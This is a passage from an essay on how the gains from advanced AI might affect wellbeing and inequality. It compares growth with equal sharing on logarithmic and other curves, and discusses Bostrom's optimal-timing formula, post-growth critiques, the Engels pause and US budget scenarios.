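The engineer Eric Drexler applies similar reasoning to conflict in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He imagines two actors, such as countries, that each hold half of all resources. If the total grows by 50%, each still has a strong motive to try for 90% of it. If the total grows 1,000-fold, half of it is already a vast improvement, and a larger share adds comparatively little. On the logarithmic curve, sharing the larger total equally adds 6.9*b* to each actor's wellbeing, and an actor that took 90% would gain only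 another 0.59*b*.

But on this curve, that extra 0.59*b* is the same however large the total is, because moving from 50% to 90% always multiplies an actor's income by 1.8. Growth does increase how much the actor could lose by starting a conflict. Suppose an attempt to take 90% either succeeds or causes a conflict that returns the actor to its income from before the growth. After 50% growth, the attempt is worthwhile even if it fails 59% of the time. After 1,000-fold growth, it is worthwhile only if it fails less than 8% of the time.

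Growth reduces the benefit of gaining a larger share only if wellbeing levels off. If wellbeing approaches a ceiling (*η* = 1.26), moving from 50% to 90% is worth about 17% as much after 1,000-fold growth as before. If wellbeing stops rising at a threshold, the move is worth nothing once incomes pass it. The argument for epsilon-magnanimity also depends on wellbeing levelling off. On the logarithmic curve, raising a group's share from 0.1% to 10% multiplies its income by 100, which does as much good in a rich world as in a poor one. Bostrom and colleagues therefore limit their claim to values that a finite amount of resources can largely satisfy.

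Drexler acknowledges that the logarithm may not describe people's motives accurately. It assigns the same value to doubling an income of $100,000 as to receiving $200 million instead of $100 million, but most people would be keener on the first. If so, abundance would reduce conflict more than the formula suggests. It would do less about the desire for power over other people, which Drexler considers a remaining problem because two rivals cannot both control each other.

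### Fivefold growth against equal shares

We can compare growth and equality using the two incomes from the discussion of equality. This time they belong to two groups of equal size, one with $20,000 a person and the other with $180,000.

Suppose AI makes total income five times as large, but the poorer group's share falls from 10% to 4%. The groups end up with $40,000 and $960,000 a person, so everyone's income at least doubles. Now suppose instead that total income only doubles and everyone gets $200,000. On the logarithmic curve, average wellbeing depends on average log income, so average wellbeing rises by 1.18*b* in the first case and 1.20*b* in the second. The total in the first case is two and a half times as large as in the second, but that doesn't quite make up for the unequal shares.

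Other curves give different results. The last column shows how much the total would have to grow, with shares of 4% and 96%, to match a doubling that is shared equally.

| Shape | Gain from unequal fivefold growth, compared with an equally shared doubling | Unequal growth needed to match the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| *η* = 0.35 | 233% | 2.5-fold |
| Logarithmic (*η* = 1) | 98% | 5.1-fold |
| Ceiling (*η* = 1.26) | 78% | 7-fold |
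| Threshold at $75,000 | 52% | 9.4-fold |
| Threshold at $200,000 | 33% | 25-fold |

With a threshold of $75,000, the richer group gains nothing in either case, because its income is already above the threshold. Only the poorer group's income matters, and $40,000 is below the threshold, so a threshold makes sharing more urgent at first. Once the total has grown 9.4-fold, however, even 4% of it gives the poorer group $75,000 a person, and equal shares have no further advantage.

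The case for growth would also be weaker if people compare their incomes with those of others. Suppose a rise in average income cancels half the wellbeing a person gains from the same percentage rise in their own income. Then the equally shared doubling would raise average wellbeing more than twice as much as the unequal fivefold growth.

The best argument for putting growth ahead of equal sharing is that growth compounds, while a government can equalise incomes only once. Suppose two economies start with the same total income. One divides it equally and grows by 2% a year. In the other, half the population gets 4% of the income and the other half gets 96%. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, the unequal economy's average wellbeing takes about 96 years to catch up if it grows by 3% a year, and about six and a half years if it grows by 18%. The argument for growth is therefore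 strong if sharing would prevent an AI boom, but weak if sharing would only slow one slightly.

### Growth in points of happiness

In the 2023 reanalysis, median happiness was 5 points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or roughly 4 points higher for every tenfold rise in income. If everyone's income grew 18% a year for 28 years, it would rise about 100-fold, and median happiness would rise about 8 points if the same relationship held.

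Four points is a modest gain. A tenfold rise in income would move someone from the middle of the happiness ranking to about the 60th percentile, based on the slope in Killingsworth's 2021 study. Life satisfaction rises more: with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the same increase in income adds 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or 14 on a 100-point scale.

The unequal fivefold growth and the equally shared doubling would each raise average happiness by about 2.1 points. With the unequal growth, the poorer group would gain 1.2 points and the richer group 3.0. With the equally shared doubling, the poorer group would gain 4.1 points and the richer group 0.2.

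These figures assume that money causes the difference in happiness, an assumption Rohrer and Wenz question. If only half of the link is causal, a tenfold rise in income adds about 2 points. The gain could also be much smaller for unhappy people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope above $100,000 implies a gain of less than 1 point for a tenfold rise. The data include few people with incomes above $500,000, so any figure for a society of multimillionaires is a guess.

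### Health, longer lives and people not yet born

Happiness points leave out much of what people hope to gain from advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that AI far more capable than people could prevent most of them.

The extra years of life, which happiness scores don't count, could easily matter more than the money. Suppose someone with 40 years to live has an average happiness of 70 out of 100. A tenfold rise in income would add 4 points for 40 years, or 160 point-years. If 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad, another 2.3 years at a happiness of 70 would add about as much.

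People not yet born complicate the argument for speed. If they count as much as people alive today, a ten-year delay would lose very little of the future's total value, while human extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom considers only people alive today, but he notes that a 2003 paper of his included future people and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Future people would also inherit any environmental damage from growth.

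### The post-growth critique

Some economists reject growth as a goal for countries that are already rich, a position known as post-growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this position to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They give three reasons for it: economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway, and extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met.

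O'Neill and colleagues expect AI to make the environmental problem worse. More efficient factories tend to produce more instead of using fewer resources, which economists call the rebound effect. Explosive growth could therefore overwhelm any resource savings from AI. They also argue that competition for profit pushes companies to neglect safety, and that an AI developed to serve endless growth might come to treat people as resources.

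Their alternative is satisficing, which means reaching an adequate level of several things, such as health, education and a stable climate, without maximizing any of them. Their proposals include caps on resource use, maximum incomes and not-for-profit ownership of AI laboratories. They prefer guaranteed jobs to a basic income, which they fear would leave people without a sense of purpose.

O'Neill and colleagues support that concern with a comparison of 417 occupations. The jobs estimated in 2013 to be easiest to automate were the less satisfying and meaningful ones. That relationship weakens or even reverses with estimates from 2023, which take account of generative AI. Growth driven by AI could therefore take away work that people value, and GDP would not measure the loss.

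The claim about income is the weakest part of the critique. It requires that wellbeing stop rising above some income, or that people get close to a ceiling at ordinary incomes, and the surveys do not clearly show either. The paper's source for the claim is a 2013 book that O'Neill co-wrote, which predates the main experience-sampling studies. Stevenson finds no clear point at which income stops raising wellbeing, but allows that there may be one at higher incomes and that loneliness or other changes can cancel the gains from growth. The Easterlin paradox gives the critique more support, because life satisfaction in developed countries has risen less than their growth would predict.

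Just meeting everyone's needs could take a lot of growth. In 2023, an equal share of world output was about $53,000 for a household of four. To raise that to $75,000, the lowest of the proposed American satiation points, the world would need to produce about 40% more. Post-growth economists do not oppose growth in poor countries, but if total world output did not grow, rich countries would have to give up a large part of their income.

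The environmental argument supports caps on resource use better than it supports an end to growth. A cap on carbon emissions limits climate damage whether or not GDP grows. If AI produced better medicines or software within the cap, stopping that growth would not protect the climate any further. Drexler expects such goods to become more important because one person's use of information doesn't reduce the amount available to others.

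The fear that an AI would pursue growth at people's expense is more speculative. O'Neill and colleagues rely on a thought experiment about a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, but a company can sell an AI system for profit without training it to maximise profit or GDP. Their warning about competition is stronger, and Bostrom and colleagues, who want rapid progress, also worry that developers in a race would spend less on safety and refuse delays.

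### What delay costs people who are poor now

People who are old, ill or poor have the most to lose from a delay, according to Bostrom. Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a risk *x* of killing everyone. Launching it immediately increases the expected length of life of people alive today, adjusted for quality, if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀/*q*₁) × (*L*₀/*L*₁)

Here *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the years a person can expect to live without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of those years. Bostrom uses 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, assuming medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Under the formula, a risk of up to 97% would then be acceptable even if life became longer but no better.

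If the expected benefits of superintelligence are more modest, the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how good someone's life already is. If superintelligence extends life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk is 44% for a comfortable person whose life becomes 1.2 times as good, and 87% for a very poor person whose life becomes five times as good. Bostrom adds that poor people also tend to have fewer years left, so giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for developing superintelligence sooner.

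When waiting makes the technology safer, some delay is usually best in the model, but seldom more than a few years. In many versions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely.

The formula also shows how much this argument depends on sharing the benefits. If a poor person gets none of them, their life becomes neither longer nor better, and the highest acceptable risk is zero. Bostrom leaves most questions about who benefits outside the paper's scope. But he and his colleagues had argued that everyone exposed to the danger is owed part of the gains, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI.

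Critics also object to the framing. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter says that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote it as a general argument for acceleration. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, says that counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65, calls support for acceleration in present circumstances "abhorrent".

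Reducing poverty doesn't have to wait for superintelligence. The transfer programme described earlier would cut extreme poverty to 1% for 0.28% of world output a year. If output grows by 2% a year, paying for the programme would put everyone else's income about seven weeks behind where it would otherwise be.

### The Engels pause

Workers can wait a long time for their part of the gains from growth, as they did in the early Industrial Revolution. Real wages in Britain stagnated between 1760 and 1840, while labour's share of income fell. The economic historian Robert Allen called this stagnation the Engels pause, after Friedrich Engels.

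Health did not make up for the stagnant wages. Stevenson reports that life expectancy and infant mortality in England and Wales broadly stagnated until the 1870s, as people crowded into cities with coal smoke and poor sanitation. Some of the improvement in people's lives came from legislation such as the Factory Act of 1833, which banned factory work for children under nine and required basic schooling for older ones.

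Stevenson thinks AI could repeat this pattern because copying a model costs almost nothing, which allows a few companies to take most of the early gains. The pause might be shorter if AI makes the economy grow much faster than it did in the 19th century. It might also never end, because British wages eventually rose in an economy that still needed workers, and an economy run on AI might not need them.

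The longer people wait for a rise in income, the larger it must be to benefit them as much over their lifetimes. Suppose a 45-year-old will live to 85. On the slope used earlier, doubling their income now would raise their life satisfaction by 0.42 points for 40 years. If they have to wait 30 years, their income must rise 16-fold to add as much total life satisfaction in the ten years they have left.

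### Four futures for the American budget

Who receives the gains first partly determines whether governments could afford to share them later. Dynan and colleagues examine this for the United States using four scenarios over the next 30 years. They start from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101% of yearly output to 175%, then add faster productivity growth.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Extra output after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, as a share of output |
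|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% | 136% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 16% | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 16% | 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% | 126% |

In the third scenario, the number of people in work ends up 2% lower than it would otherwise have been, and in the fourth, 6% lower. Dynan and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the four scenarios.

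If the richest fifth start with half of all income, average wellbeing on the logarithmic curve rises by 0.15*b* when everyone gains, but by only 0.06*b* when the same growth goes to the richest fifth. In the fourth scenario it rises by 0.11*b*, although output grows more than twice as much as in the first. If 6% of people also lost half their income, the 0.11*b* gain would fall to about 0.06*b*.

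Debt rises relative to output in all four scenarios, though by less than in the official projections. It rises less when the richest fifth receive the extra income than when everyone gains, because richer people pay higher tax rates. The fourth scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the second but ends with the same debt. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of the additional income if it went only to capital, compared with 26% if the richest fifth received it partly as pay. At the higher rate, debt would fall to 81% of output.

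Much of the improvement may also never happen, because it relies on government spending growing more slowly than the economy. In the first scenario, debt ends up 39 points below the official projection. Slower spending growth accounts for 30 of those points, and higher revenue relative to output for only 2. Pensions would fall behind wages, and many public services would shrink relative to private spending. If Congress kept spending in line with the economy, as it has usually done outside the largest benefit programmes, much of the money that appears available for redistribution would not be there.

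### Whether sharing can wait

Growth alone has not made Americans eager to share the gains. Dynan and colleagues note that median personal income, adjusted for inflation, is more than 50% higher than it was half a century ago, yet there is little public support for higher taxes. Congress has expanded health coverage for people with low incomes, but it also passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025 and large benefit cuts in 2025.

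A promise to share later is therefore a gamble for people with low incomes. Suppose someone on $20,000 can either have $40,000 now or support faster growth that will give them $200,000 if the government eventually shares the gains. If their income would stay at $20,000 without sharing, the gamble is worthwhile on the logarithmic curve when the chance of sharing is above 30%. If they would lose half their income because AI replaced their job, the chance must be above 46%. If they would lose nine-tenths, it must be above 65%.

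Waiting could also make sharing less likely. Dynan and colleagues warn that by the time it is clear that owners of capital are taking most of the gains, those owners may be powerful enough to block redistribution. Bostrom and colleagues describe a more extreme danger, in which automated surveillance and security let a regime keep power without public support and take a larger share of national output.

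Adopting every policy at once would also be risky, because a basic income or much higher taxes on capital would be expensive mistakes if AI turned out to have modest effects. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with small versions of policies that would be useful in several scenarios. One is wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take a lower-paid one. An earlier American programme for workers displaced by trade paid half of the difference for up to two years to those aged 50 and over, but people laid off since mid-2022 cannot join it. Another is a small public fund that buys shares in companies.

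Congress could also set an automatic trigger, such as requiring the fund to buy more stock once capital's share of national income passed a certain level. The purchases would then begin without a new vote, and opponents would have to get a future Congress to repeal the trigger to stop them.

Countries also have a reason to agree on sharing before they know who will gain most. Suppose AI will give one of two countries $900,000 a person and the other $100,000, and each has an even chance of getting the larger amount. On the logarithmic curve, that gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed $300,000 a person, so both would prefer to split the total equally and receive $500,000 a person. Bostrom and colleagues recommend an insurance scheme of this kind while the outcome is still uncertain. A country that thought its chance of getting the larger amount was above about 73% would refuse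 an equal split, although it might still accept one that gave it more than half.
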